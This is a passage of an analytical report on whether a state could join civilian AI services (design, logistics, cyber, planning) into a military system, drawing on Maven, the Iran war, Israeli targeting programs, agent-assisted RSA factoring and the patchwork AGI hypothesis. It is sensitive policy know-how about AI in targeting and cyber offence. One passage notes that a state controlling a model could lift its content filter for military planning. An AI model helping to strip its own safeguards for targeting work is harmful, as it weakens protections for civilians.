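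Andersen Air Force Base's *DAF completes Architecture Demonstration and Evaluation 5* reports that a July 2021 exercise used STITCHES to translate data and combine threat reports into common tracks, and began the tool's transfer from DARPA to the Air Force. The Air Force has since flown STITCHES again at a base in Arizona, according to Carkhuff's *350th Spectrum Warfare Wing and Partners Demonstrate New EMS Capabilities*.

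These tests are good evidence that engineers can join systems that nobody designed to work together. They are weaker evidence about A's civilian services, because the forces involved already had military radars, weapons and trained crews. DARPA was also describing its own product, and its announcement gives no failure rates.

The organisational problems with STITCHES proved harder than the software. Tim Grayson, who ran the DARPA office responsible for it, said that it fell outside the responsibilities of the offices in charge of individual systems, and that its end user "does not fully exist", ExecutiveGov reported. A might have the same problem if its trade and defence ministries had separate budgets and neither was responsible for connecting the services.

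Two software executives, Rebesco and Manganiello (2024), propose a similar approach for AI models in *Rethinking the Role of a Systems Integrator for Artificial Intelligence*. They want the Defense Department to keep a catalogue of competing models and send each piece of data to whichever model suits it best at that moment. This is close to Drexler's matching of tasks to services, and they argue that the matching would take few resources compared with running the models.

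Their company, Striveworks, could profit from such a market. But models get worse as conditions change, which is a good reason to replace them often. An enemy can speed up this decline with simple camouflage and deception that take days to deploy and cost a few hundred dollars. If this is right, A would have to keep testing and replacing its services after joining them, while B kept trying to fool them.

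### AI agents as integrators

Much of the work of connecting services is reading documentation, writing code to translate between them, testing it and fixing what breaks. AI agents can now do a good deal of this work, and common protocols reduce the amount needed. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to give models a standard way to reach outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in 2025, lets agents built by different companies exchange messages and tasks.

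In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that the spread of such standards may do as much for general capability as improvements in the agents themselves. They expect networks of agents to stay sparse while deploying an agent is expensive. If standards cut the cost of integration to almost nothing, the networks could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for them. But a protocol only settles how services exchange a request, and doesn't ensure that both sides mean the same thing by a term such as "available".

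The factoring records of September 2026 show what agents can do with existing software. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to make a very large number. According to Scientific American, the company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of such numbers in 1991 as a factoring challenge.

The best practical method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve, which works in stages. A simpler related method shows the idea. To factor 1,649, it divides 41² by 1,649, which leaves a remainder of 32, and then 43², which leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by 1,649 leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649, giving 1,649 = 17 × 97. For a very large number, a stage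 called sieving collects billions of useful relations like these, and an enormous matrix calculation then determines which ones to combine.

The previous factoring record, set in 2020, was for a 250-digit number. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, reported that the computation took about 2,700 core-years, 2,450 of them for sieving. A core-year is the work one processor core does in a year. Tens of thousands of machines around the world shared the job for a few months, running the open-source program CADO-NFS.

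On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition factored a 260-digit number, RSA-260, with a heavily optimised version of the same program. Cognition's Devin agents helped write and speed up code that moved the heaviest calculations to graphics processors (GPUs). They also helped tune the settings and organise the runs. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the sieving produced 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct. The whole computation used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, but took only about two weeks because many GPUs worked in parallel. Lu put the practical cost of sieving at about a tenth of the previous best publicly known figure.

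Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle GPUs to factor RSA-896, a number 34 bits longer (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). That was still the record on 1 December, according to the online tracker *Is RSA broken?* (2026), which attributes the year's advances to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. The 2,048-bit keys that protect most traffic are currently far too long to factor.

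A's engineers would need similar help. The agents took software built for one kind of machine, reworked the slow parts for another and helped to run a large operation, while people chose the goal. But factoring is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying two numbers. Some parts of a military integration layer can be tested almost as well. For instance, software can confirm that a drone's position arrived in the right format. But no comparable test can confirm that a supply plan will survive a week of enemy attacks. CADO-NFS also had the same purpose before and after the agents worked on it, so the records are better evidence about what it takes to adapt software than about the military knowledge a civilian service may lack.

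By November, agents were improving the methods too. Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack older 1,024-bit keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). On 25 November Google released six mathematical papers that Cogentic, a team of agents running on its Gemini 4 model, produced with no human involvement after the initial prompt. One gives a factoring algorithm with a better proven speed than the previous best, from 1992 (Faisal, 2026, *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*). The algorithm has no practical use against encryption, but agents that can devise methods as well as connect existing ones could fill some of the gaps between A's services.

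### The patchwork hypothesis

A group of connected services may also be able to do things that none of its members can. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it, with every task going to whichever agent has the right skills or tools. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis, and by AGI they mean a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. They expect specialised agents to remain common even as general models improve, because most tasks don't justify the price of the best model.

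The paper's example is a financial report. A coordinating agent sends one agent to find news and company filings, has a second extract the revenue and income figures, and gives the figures to a third, which can write and run code to analyse the trend. The coordinator then writes the summary. None of the four agents could have produced the report alone. If A replaced the filings with satellite photographs and the revenue figures with data on fuel deliveries, a similar group might estimate when B's army would be ready to move.

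Software agents can exchange information faster than a human staff can, and one coordinator can deal with all of them directly, without layers of managers. Copies of the same model are also less likely than people to work against each other. Tomašev and colleagues add that a network's abilities could jump with a better orchestrator. A single new program might then raise the military value of services that A had owned for years, and give B little warning.

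The hypothesis supports the counterargument on the issue of inspection. If B's experts tested A's four services one at a time and found each of them harmless, they still wouldn't know what the four could do together. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on governing economies of AI agents, draws on the hypothesis to make the same point, that verifying each agent doesn't ensure the whole system is safe. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of data. A could do this on its own networks, but B would need A's permission or covert access.

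In other respects the hypothesis concerns a different danger. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about general intelligence that emerges unplanned and perhaps unnoticed. They point out that developers who build a modular system on purpose at least have a chance to include safeguards. A's government would build its system on purpose, but would leave out any safeguard that interfered with military use. It would also need much less than general intelligence. A system that can keep drones supplied and choose their targets threatens B even if it is useless at law or medicine. The counterargument could therefore be right even if the patchwork hypothesis is wrong.

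The hypothesis rests more on reasoning than on experiment, and the financial report is an imagined case. Some of the supporting evidence is also out of date. The paper put the limit for most models at software tasks of under three hours, but current models often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Recent successes with teams of agents support the hypothesis only partly, because Cogentic's agents all run on one powerful general model. Cogentic's papers show what such a model can do when many agents divide the work, but not that services trained only for narrow tasks could do the same, which Ngo doubted in 2019. If A's services already share a general model, A has less need of a patchwork, because the model provides much of the general ability.

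Tomašev and colleagues also describe a weaker version of their hypothesis, in which software sets the objectives, coordinates the work, and hires human experts for narrow jobs or physical work. An army would probably have its officers set the objectives and leave the coordination and much of the specialised work to software. This is easier to build than the system in the paper because officers can step in wherever the services fall short.

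## What design, logistics, cyber and planning services would supply

How often those officers would have to step in depends on how much military work the four services can already do. The model underneath a service is probably the easiest part to carry over. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that Google released its Gemini 3.5 Flash model to the public and the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026. By August, 1.7 million people were using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for such models, and had built 100,000 custom agents on it. Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the essay, works for the part of Google that sells to governments, and a count of users doesn't establish that the agents are any good. Still, an army that can get a model on the day of its public release doesn't have to begin by training its own. State A would have to add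 data, hardware, testing and the authority to act, in amounts that differ a good deal between the services.

### Design

A's design service now plans factories, and its closest military use would be designing equipment and the production lines to make it. Much of its skill would still apply, because air flows over a military drone's wing as it does over a crop sprayer's, and A's machine tools have the same limits whatever they cut. The service would lack data on how equipment fails under jamming or gunfire, which armed forces collect in secret trials and in wars. A would also need test ranges, a supply of explosives and guidance sensors, and an official with the power to order weapons.

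A design service that also helped with research could matter more than any single product. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, focuses on the pace of science. It gives the example of the marine chronometer, which clockmakers developed for merchant shipping and which then let European navies threaten countries they had never been able to reach.

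Pruet and colleagues' main example is undersea sensing. If AI made research in this field ten times faster by 2030, the next ten years would bring a century of progress at the old pace, and by 2040 navies would have sensors otherwise expected around 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. The researchers calculate that, before the twelfth is first deployed, the science would be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be when the submarines retire.

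The missile submarines that Jervis thought were stabilising have to be hard to find. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on their submarines staying hidden. If B's admirals came to think that A's laboratories might soon make submarines easy to find, they would start to doubt their ability to retaliate, even if A had not yet built any new detectors.

The research behind better submarine detectors could be entirely civilian. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance around a metal hull, but they have to be kept very cold. One that worked at higher temperatures would greatly benefit power grids and hospitals, and would also make submarine detectors more practical at sea. When Pruet and colleagues wrote, AI was beginning to show promise in the search for such materials, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. They also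 mention batteries. Makers of electric vans want batteries with higher energy density, which would also help anyone trying to keep sixty drones over a border.

Pruet and colleagues offer the tenfold figure as an illustration, not a forecast. They cite both Microsoft's ambition to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 and Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI might slow science down by helping researchers get good predictions out of wrong theories. The gain is also smaller if AI can speed up only part of the work, because Amdahl's law applies to laboratories as it does to computers. If half of a project's time goes on building prototypes and testing them at sea, and AI makes only the other half ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times faster, and the decade yields about 18 years of progress instead of 100.

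Making eighteen years of progress in ten would still worry a navy that orders its submarines decades ahead. Much of the money for AI is coming from outside the armed forces. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on computing infrastructure in 2025, when the Pentagon's whole budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion. A's armed forces could get faster research as a by-product of this civilian spending, but they would still have to pay for the detectors and put them in the sea.

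### Logistics

A's shipping service needs the least adaptation for military use, because military transport staff mostly schedule cargo. *The DARPA advanced logistics project* (2003), an article about a military research programme, begins with the delivery problems of FedEx and UPS and the inventories of Ford and General Motors.

Armed forces have used AI to plan logistics since the Gulf War of 1991, when US planners had to check whether they had enough transport to carry out each plan for deploying forces to the Gulf. DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, combined a database with routines that captured expert analysis, and cut the time for these checks from four days to hours. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020), a history of DARPA's work on AI, describes DART as the first major operational military deployment of AI.

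DART only checked plans that people had written, and it couldn't make up for bad cargo records. More than 500 ships and 10,000 aircraft unloaded in the region, but much of what they carried never reached the troops, according to Route Fifty's *Problems in first Gulf War spurred new system* (2003). The paperwork for many containers listed the contents as general cargo, and thousands sat in the ports under newer arrivals. A's shipping service might keep better records, since a commercial carrier has to track its containers to keep its customers.

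U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the American military, had far more capable software for the war on Iran that began in February 2026. Its commander, General Randall Reed, said "smart" systems helped staff see what was happening and develop options faster, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026). At the time, the command was sending aircraft through alternative airfields and spreading out its fuel stores.

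*Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the command moved its data scientists onto the floor of the operations centre, where officers brought them problems and expected a working prototype within 24 hours. They produced about 33 applications in two weeks. One picked out the diplomatic cables that affected bases and overflight rights. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the past day's flights and cargo for the commander, including what had arrived late, a job that used to take four or five people several hours. These figures come from the command's own chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, and they measure staff time saved, not whether anything arrived sooner.

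The engineers could work so fast because they built inside Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that already combined flight paths, ship positions and classified intelligence. A's shipping service would start without any of this data. It would need the army's stock records, the rates at which units use fuel and ammunition, and a way to account for the enemy bombing the port. A would also have to find the lorries and ships, and give someone the power to requisition them.

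The same skill could help A attack B's supplies. If A's shipping service can identify the bridge whose loss would most disrupt A's supplies, it could do the same for B's bridges once A had good maps and traffic data for B's territory. Transportation Command set up a targeting cell in 2024, and Colonel Michael McFeeters, who heads its special activities division, told DefenseScoop that the command's expertise "readily translates into a deep familiarity with adversary approaches to logistics".

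### Cyber

A military version of A's network service would look for weaknesses in B's computers instead of A's. The central skill is the same whoever owns the computers. A flaw is a place where a program does something its programmers never intended. To find one, a person or an AI has to understand what the code actually does, think of circumstances the programmers overlooked, and confirm that the program does something unintended in them.

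After that, defenders and attackers have different work to do. A defender has to write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else and install it on every machine. An attacker has to find a target that runs the faulty program, get access to it, stay unnoticed and achieve something useful. Attackers may need only one machine that somebody forgot to update, but they also need to know a lot about a network whose owners are trying to hide it.

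Many of A's and B's computers probably run the same commercial software, so A's defenders would find some of B's weaknesses while looking for their own. If A reports a weakness to the software's maker, both countries get the repair. Keeping quiet would leave B exposed, along with A's own hospitals and banks, unless A can repair its own copies in secret. A would face this choice more often with a faster network service, and B could not easily tell what A chose.

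Codebreaking involves the same overlap. The factoring records that AI agents helped set in September 2026 can prompt a bank to replace old keys and an intelligence agency to go back through messages it intercepted years ago.

States are already using AI in cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a cyber-espionage campaign against organisations in several countries.

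Pruet and colleagues use cyber security as their example of "spiky AI", meaning AI with extraordinary abilities in a narrow area. They treat it as an intermediate case between AI that improves gently as developers spend more and AI that improves abruptly. Spiky AI suits the recomposition argument, which doesn't depend on general intelligence. But they list how much AI will lower the resources needed for a cyberattack as an open question.

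A's network service would need very little new hardware. It would mainly need intelligence about B's networks. A's engineers would have to rehearse on copies of those networks, since a trial on the real ones could reveal the operation, and the copies would be only as accurate as the intelligence. A would also need people with legal authority to enter foreign systems and to judge what else might fail when they did. Developers can try to remove offensive skills from a model in training, but offensive and defensive skills overlap, so defenders are likely to lose some of what they need too.

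### Planning

A's planning service divides scarce resources across the economy, much as a military staff divides aircraft and ammunition between operations. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, an AI system for military planning. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Thunderforge would combine Scale's agents with Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models, and that the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would get it first. Its intended uses include developing campaigns, allocating resources across a whole theatre of war and making strategic assessments, according to Defense One (2025).

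Scale AI promised that its agents would work "always under human oversight". The company now claims in an advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, that AI agents cut planning time by 36%. Published experiments are a better guide to what a planning service can do than a supplier's figure.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used an ordinary commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, to plan a battle in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The model was given short extracts from military doctrine, a description of the terrain and a list of every unit on both sides, and was asked for a course of action, meaning a plan that gave one order to each friendly unit. The 16 friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective. A plan gained ten points for each unit that crossed and each enemy it destroyed,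 and lost ten for each retreat and each friendly loss. In some versions the model also received an image of the battlefield, or revised its plan after one or two rounds of advice from a person.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version and ran each plan ten times. Even without advice, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems built for this scenario, the best of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version with advice came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. But it lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier systems, possibly because the model gave orders only at the start, while the others could keep adjusting theirs. The game's built-in software controlled the enemy, which mostly stayed in fixed positions.

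In this experiment, a civilian model needed no military training to produce a passable plan, only about a page of instructions and a connection to the game. That is good evidence that recomposition is easy in this respect, but the experiment is poor evidence about war because a real opponent would have moved the guns.

The U.S. Air Force has since run more realistic tests, with serving officers and several companies' software, in a series called DASH. In the second test, in 2025, an algorithm took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an official admitting that not all of the algorithm's options were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather (Breaking Defense, 2025), so an officer in a hurry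 could easily miss them.

The third test went much better. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the software weighed risk, fuel, timing and routes in under a minute. Judges considered 97% of the best tool's options viable, against 48% of those from people, who took about 19 minutes. But this compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, and the test is weak evidence of whether the developers had fixed the kind of error that spoiled the earlier test. One participating officer described some of the results as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point.

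Language models do worse when they have to work out what the problem is. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 of them on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff establishes its tasks, limits and risks before anyone proposes a course of action. For each of ten invented crises, a model received ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory, and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another model marked the briefs against 1,257 requirements that planning experts wrote. Its verdicts matched those of four qualified planners about as often as the planners' verdicts matched one another.

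The best model got 62% of the items right. The main group of models got 58% right when a document stated the answer outright, but only 33% when they had to infer it. They were especially weak at identifying what the commander still needed to find out and which decisions lay ahead. Most failures were omissions, which are hard to spot in a fluent brief, but every brief also contained a few errors, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. A planning team needs a week or more to write a brief, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had none by human staffs to compare, so nobody knows whether a tired human staff would score higher than 62%. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which leads Thunderforge and has little reason to make AI planners look bad.

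The two sets of results are fairly consistent. AI can produce good options quickly once people have defined the problem and listed the forces, but it is less reliable at defining the problem. A's planning service would therefore need officers to define its problems, as well as doctrine, secret intelligence about B, and war games against people trying to beat it.

The service might also need its restrictions removed. In the MA-Bench tests, a content filter stopped Claude Fable 5.1 partway through nine briefs on two of the crises. On the others, Fable did about as well as Claude Opus 5, which had the third-highest score. Fable was narrow on those two crises because of what it was permitted to do, and A could lift such a restriction if it controlled the model.

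### What the four services lack

| Service | Closest military task | What carries over | Data to add | Hardware and testing to add | Authority to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Designing weapons and sensors | Modelling of materials, parts and production | Results of secret trials; combat failures | Test ranges, explosives, production lines | Power to order weapons |
| Logistics | Deploying and supplying forces | Routing, loading and scheduling | Military stocks and rates of use; threats to routes | Transport and fuel stores; exercises under simulated attack | Power to requisition transport |
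| Cyber | Entering or disabling B's networks | Finding flaws | Intelligence on B's networks | Little hardware; rehearsal on copies of B's systems | Legal power to enter foreign systems |
| Planning | Drafting courses of action | Reading reports and dividing scarce resources | Doctrine, orders, intelligence on B's forces | Secure computers; war games against people | A commander who can issue the orders |

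Joining the four services fills few of these gaps. If none of them has data on B's air defences, the combination has none either. Somebody also has to connect them. A might gain a better match between things that limit one another.

Suppose A's factories make 20 drone batteries a week and its lorries can deliver 25 to the border, so the drones get 20. If the design service raises production to 40, the drones get 25, because the lorries are now the limit. If the shipping service instead raises delivery capacity to 40, the drones still get 20. If both succeed, the drones get 40, a gain of 20 batteries a week, compared with five from the design service's improvement alone and none from the shipping service's. The planning service would work out each week which limit matters most. The gain disappears if something else runs short first, such as chargers or trained crews. Any good supply officer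 could do the same sums, so the case for joining the services is that they might do them every hour and for thousands of parts.

Researchers demonstrated the link between planning and logistics software decades ago. *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* (Bienkowski, 1996) describes a program called SOCAP that helped a planner build a course of action. A second program added the supporting units and their transport needs, and a third, DART, checked whether the ships and aircraft could deliver everything. The planner could then change the plan and try again. SRI International, the research institute that built SOCAP, showed it to American commanders in early 1992. By Bienkowski's account, the demonstrations established the "feasibility (but not the operational effectiveness)" of the approach. The knowledge in SOCAP came from a staff college's teaching scenario.

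Getting such a link into daily use has proved much harder. Fikes and Garvey describe a DARPA programme, begun in 1996, that aimed to cut the response time for a new air mission from days to hours or minutes. Demonstrations suggested this was possible, but the cost and risk of changing existing systems kept most of the results out of service. A successor programme broke old plans into fragments that software could reassemble into new ones, but it also failed to fit the systems the Air Force was using. The problem persisted in 2026, when a student paper by Rodrigues in Air University's *Epic Fury*, a collection of lessons from the Iran war, argued that the Air Force still had to build live supply data into the centres that plan its air operations.

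Combining data can save labour. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a 20-person American team using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. But this doesn't show that a combined system can do things no human staff could do.

Adding design to the loop is still conjecture, because none of these demonstrations had a design service changing the equipment while the planners were using it. The closest case is Transportation Command's, where engineers rewrote software within a day of hearing a complaint, but a new battery mount would also have to be manufactured and drop-tested. Using the network service to find the flaws that would most disrupt B's side of a particular plan is also conjecture, at least on the published evidence.

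The boldest version of the claim is that a small improvement in how far ahead a joined system can plan could bring a sudden military advantage. Pruet and colleagues discuss traps, where a move looks attractive unless the planner looks far enough ahead. Suppose A leaves a supply road lightly guarded. Taking it looks good to B for three moves, but on the fifth B runs out of fuel. If B's staff can reliably look only three moves ahead and A's system can look six, A can set traps that B cannot see. To set this one, A's planning service would need accurate fuel and transport times from its shipping service.

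Pruet and colleagues offer this as a theoretical possibility and link it to the computing power each side can use. The MA-Bench results are discouraging, though the benchmark tests mission analysis, which is a different task from searching through moves and countermoves. Models were weakest on the steps that required them to anticipate decisions, and giving them more computing time to reason changed their scores only slightly, sometimes for the worse.

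## Military systems already assembled from separate parts

In recent wars, the United States, Israel and Ukraine have used systems that combine parts from many suppliers, including companies that mostly serve civilians. These systems are the closest thing to a test of whether A could turn its services into a military system. The useful details about each are which parts were commercial and which were military, who combined them, how long that took and what failed.

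### Maven

The American system, Maven Smart System, began as a narrow service. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and in 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring in AI, starting with image recognition that could pick out vehicles and people. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes how the system that grew out of this project puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. A user can click on a vehicle that the software has marked with a yellow box, compare the forces within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

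A's engineers built something similar for their sixty drones, including the feedback at the end. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving the detections from one to the next by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was the project's founding director, recalled that staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that is even roughly right, an army can gain a great deal by connecting services without improving any of them.

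Many of the system's parts were commercial. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, counted at least 21 software and AI companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, IBM and the satellite operator Maxar, and some interviewees put the total as high as 70. Palantir, which became the main software supplier, built the system on a platform that police forces and private companies also use. The military supplied drone video, intercepted signals, lists of known targets and weapons. A government mapping agency produced image-recognition models. By 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

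The contractor ECS Federal did much of the work of combining the parts. It found companies, signed them up and sometimes dropped them, and the programme could give two of them the same job to compare their software. The users came from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice. Its Scarlet Dragon exercises started in 2020 around a table in the headquarters basement, according to the U.S. Department of War, and later included live fire. Developers worked in 90-day cycles that ended with soldiers trying the new version, and some company engineers deployed abroad with the corps.

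Probasco judges all this was perhaps "more of an organizational feat than a technical one". Cukor's team began with an intelligence brigade and then switched to artillery, so the intelligence staff lost money they had planned to spend. Some companies worked at a loss or before they had a contract.

Nine years passed between the first image recognition and the war on Iran, but individual parts could be added much faster. Palantir announced in November 2024, 15 months before the war began, that it would bring Anthropic's Claude model to classified networks. Still, models weren't interchangeable. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over terms of use in 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that connecting a model to classified systems took so much work that he couldn't simply turn on a few others.

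With Claude, the system can answer questions asked in ordinary language and look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports figures for the gain from an unnamed official at the mapping agency. Staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before image recognition, 1,000 with it and 5,000 once they also had Claude. The figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

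Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and under 30% in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84%, according to Pentagon data from 2024 that Livingstone (2026) cites in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The software has probably improved since. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises also learned to switch an algorithm off when they saw its accuracy fall. But the 20-person team that matched the work of 2,000 did so in exercises, where mistakes do much less harm than in a war.

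An early mistake may have come in October 2019, during the raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software spotted a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it, according to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Detecting the vehicle did not show who was inside. A survivor, who lost an arm, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The American military rejected his claim.

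### The war on Iran and the Minab school

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Steckler puts the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined the intelligence into one picture, identified which unit was best placed to hit each target, and drafted plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions.

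Not all of that speed came from software. Central Command had spent decades compiling a list of fixed targets in the region (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*), so much of the work for the first day may already have been done. The speed also did not win the war, though former officials said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the systems had largely done what their programmers intended. One of them, Steven Feldstein, thought that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory.

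On the first morning, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. According to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT, reported deaths range from about 120 children to the 168 children and 14 adults given by Iranian state media. Just Security reports that the building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and that the Defense Intelligence Agency still classed it as a military target.

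Journalists have published several explanations of how an old label led to a strike. According to one, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but nobody had linked the tool to the military's official target database. This account comes from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late.

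Another explanation is haste. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the warnings appeared in the platform staff used to develop targets (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

Maven's role is disputed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said had overlooked changes visible from space and a school that anyone could find online. They also said the military mainly used AI for unknown or moving targets. By September, an unreleased Pentagon review had reportedly listed reliance on Maven among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm (International Business Times UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported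 that Maven had recommended the site (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported that month in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People could have left a wrong record in the database, Maven could have put it forward, and hurried staff could have accepted it. If so, Minab is an example of a shared error making checks unreliable, because a reviewer with the same old photographs would have had little reason to object. Connecting the analyst's tool to the target database might have saved the school, but the existing connections moved the old label towards a weapon faster than before. If A joined its services, any wrong entry in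 its civilian records could reach a weapon the same way.

Claude's role in the war is only partly known. According to CSIS, Anthropic's models had supplied Maven's language features up to that point. Albergotti reports that Claude quickly scanned and summarised documents, and that language models were far from able to make targeting decisions. The Decoder describes a larger role, reporting that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets inside Maven on the first day. Albergotti's version fits better with CSIS's description, in which image recognition detects the targets and the language model handles text and patterns. Text work can still influence targeting, though, because a summary that leaves out a school affects what a commander chooses.

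*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government told a court its strikes on Iran had also used Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's AI company. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab. None of these accounts establishes whether Claude processed the file on the school. If a supplier doesn't know what its own model did inside such a system, B's analysts would be unlikely to work it out from abroad.

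### Israel's targeting systems and the commercial cloud

Israel's army used separate programs in Gaza to recommend buildings and people as targets and to track those people. Most of what outsiders know about these programs comes from unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham, of the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. *A mass assassination factory* (2023) describes the Gospel, which recommends buildings to strike. *Lavender* (2024), which relies on six officers, describes the Lavender program, which scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a targeted person entered the family home.

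According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. The army checked a sample, found the program wrong in about one case in ten, and then used it widely. Officers often spent around 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If the sample's error rate held for the full list, about 3,700 people on it had at most a loose connection to a militant group. At that pace, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

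The army rejects this account. It says it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says its analysts must examine each target independently and check that an attack would comply with international law. Both sides therefore describe software that combines separate sources for a person to act on. They disagree about whether that person did much more than approve the software's output. The answer matters greatly to the legality of the strikes, but much less to whether an army can assemble such a system.

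The Israeli army had its own targeting programs, and at least one was in use by 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day. The army used commercial services alongside these programs. A colonel who ran its computing centre told a conference in 2024 that the army's own servers had run short of capacity when the ground invasion began, and that it had turned to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for storage and AI (Abraham, *Order from Amazon*, 2024).

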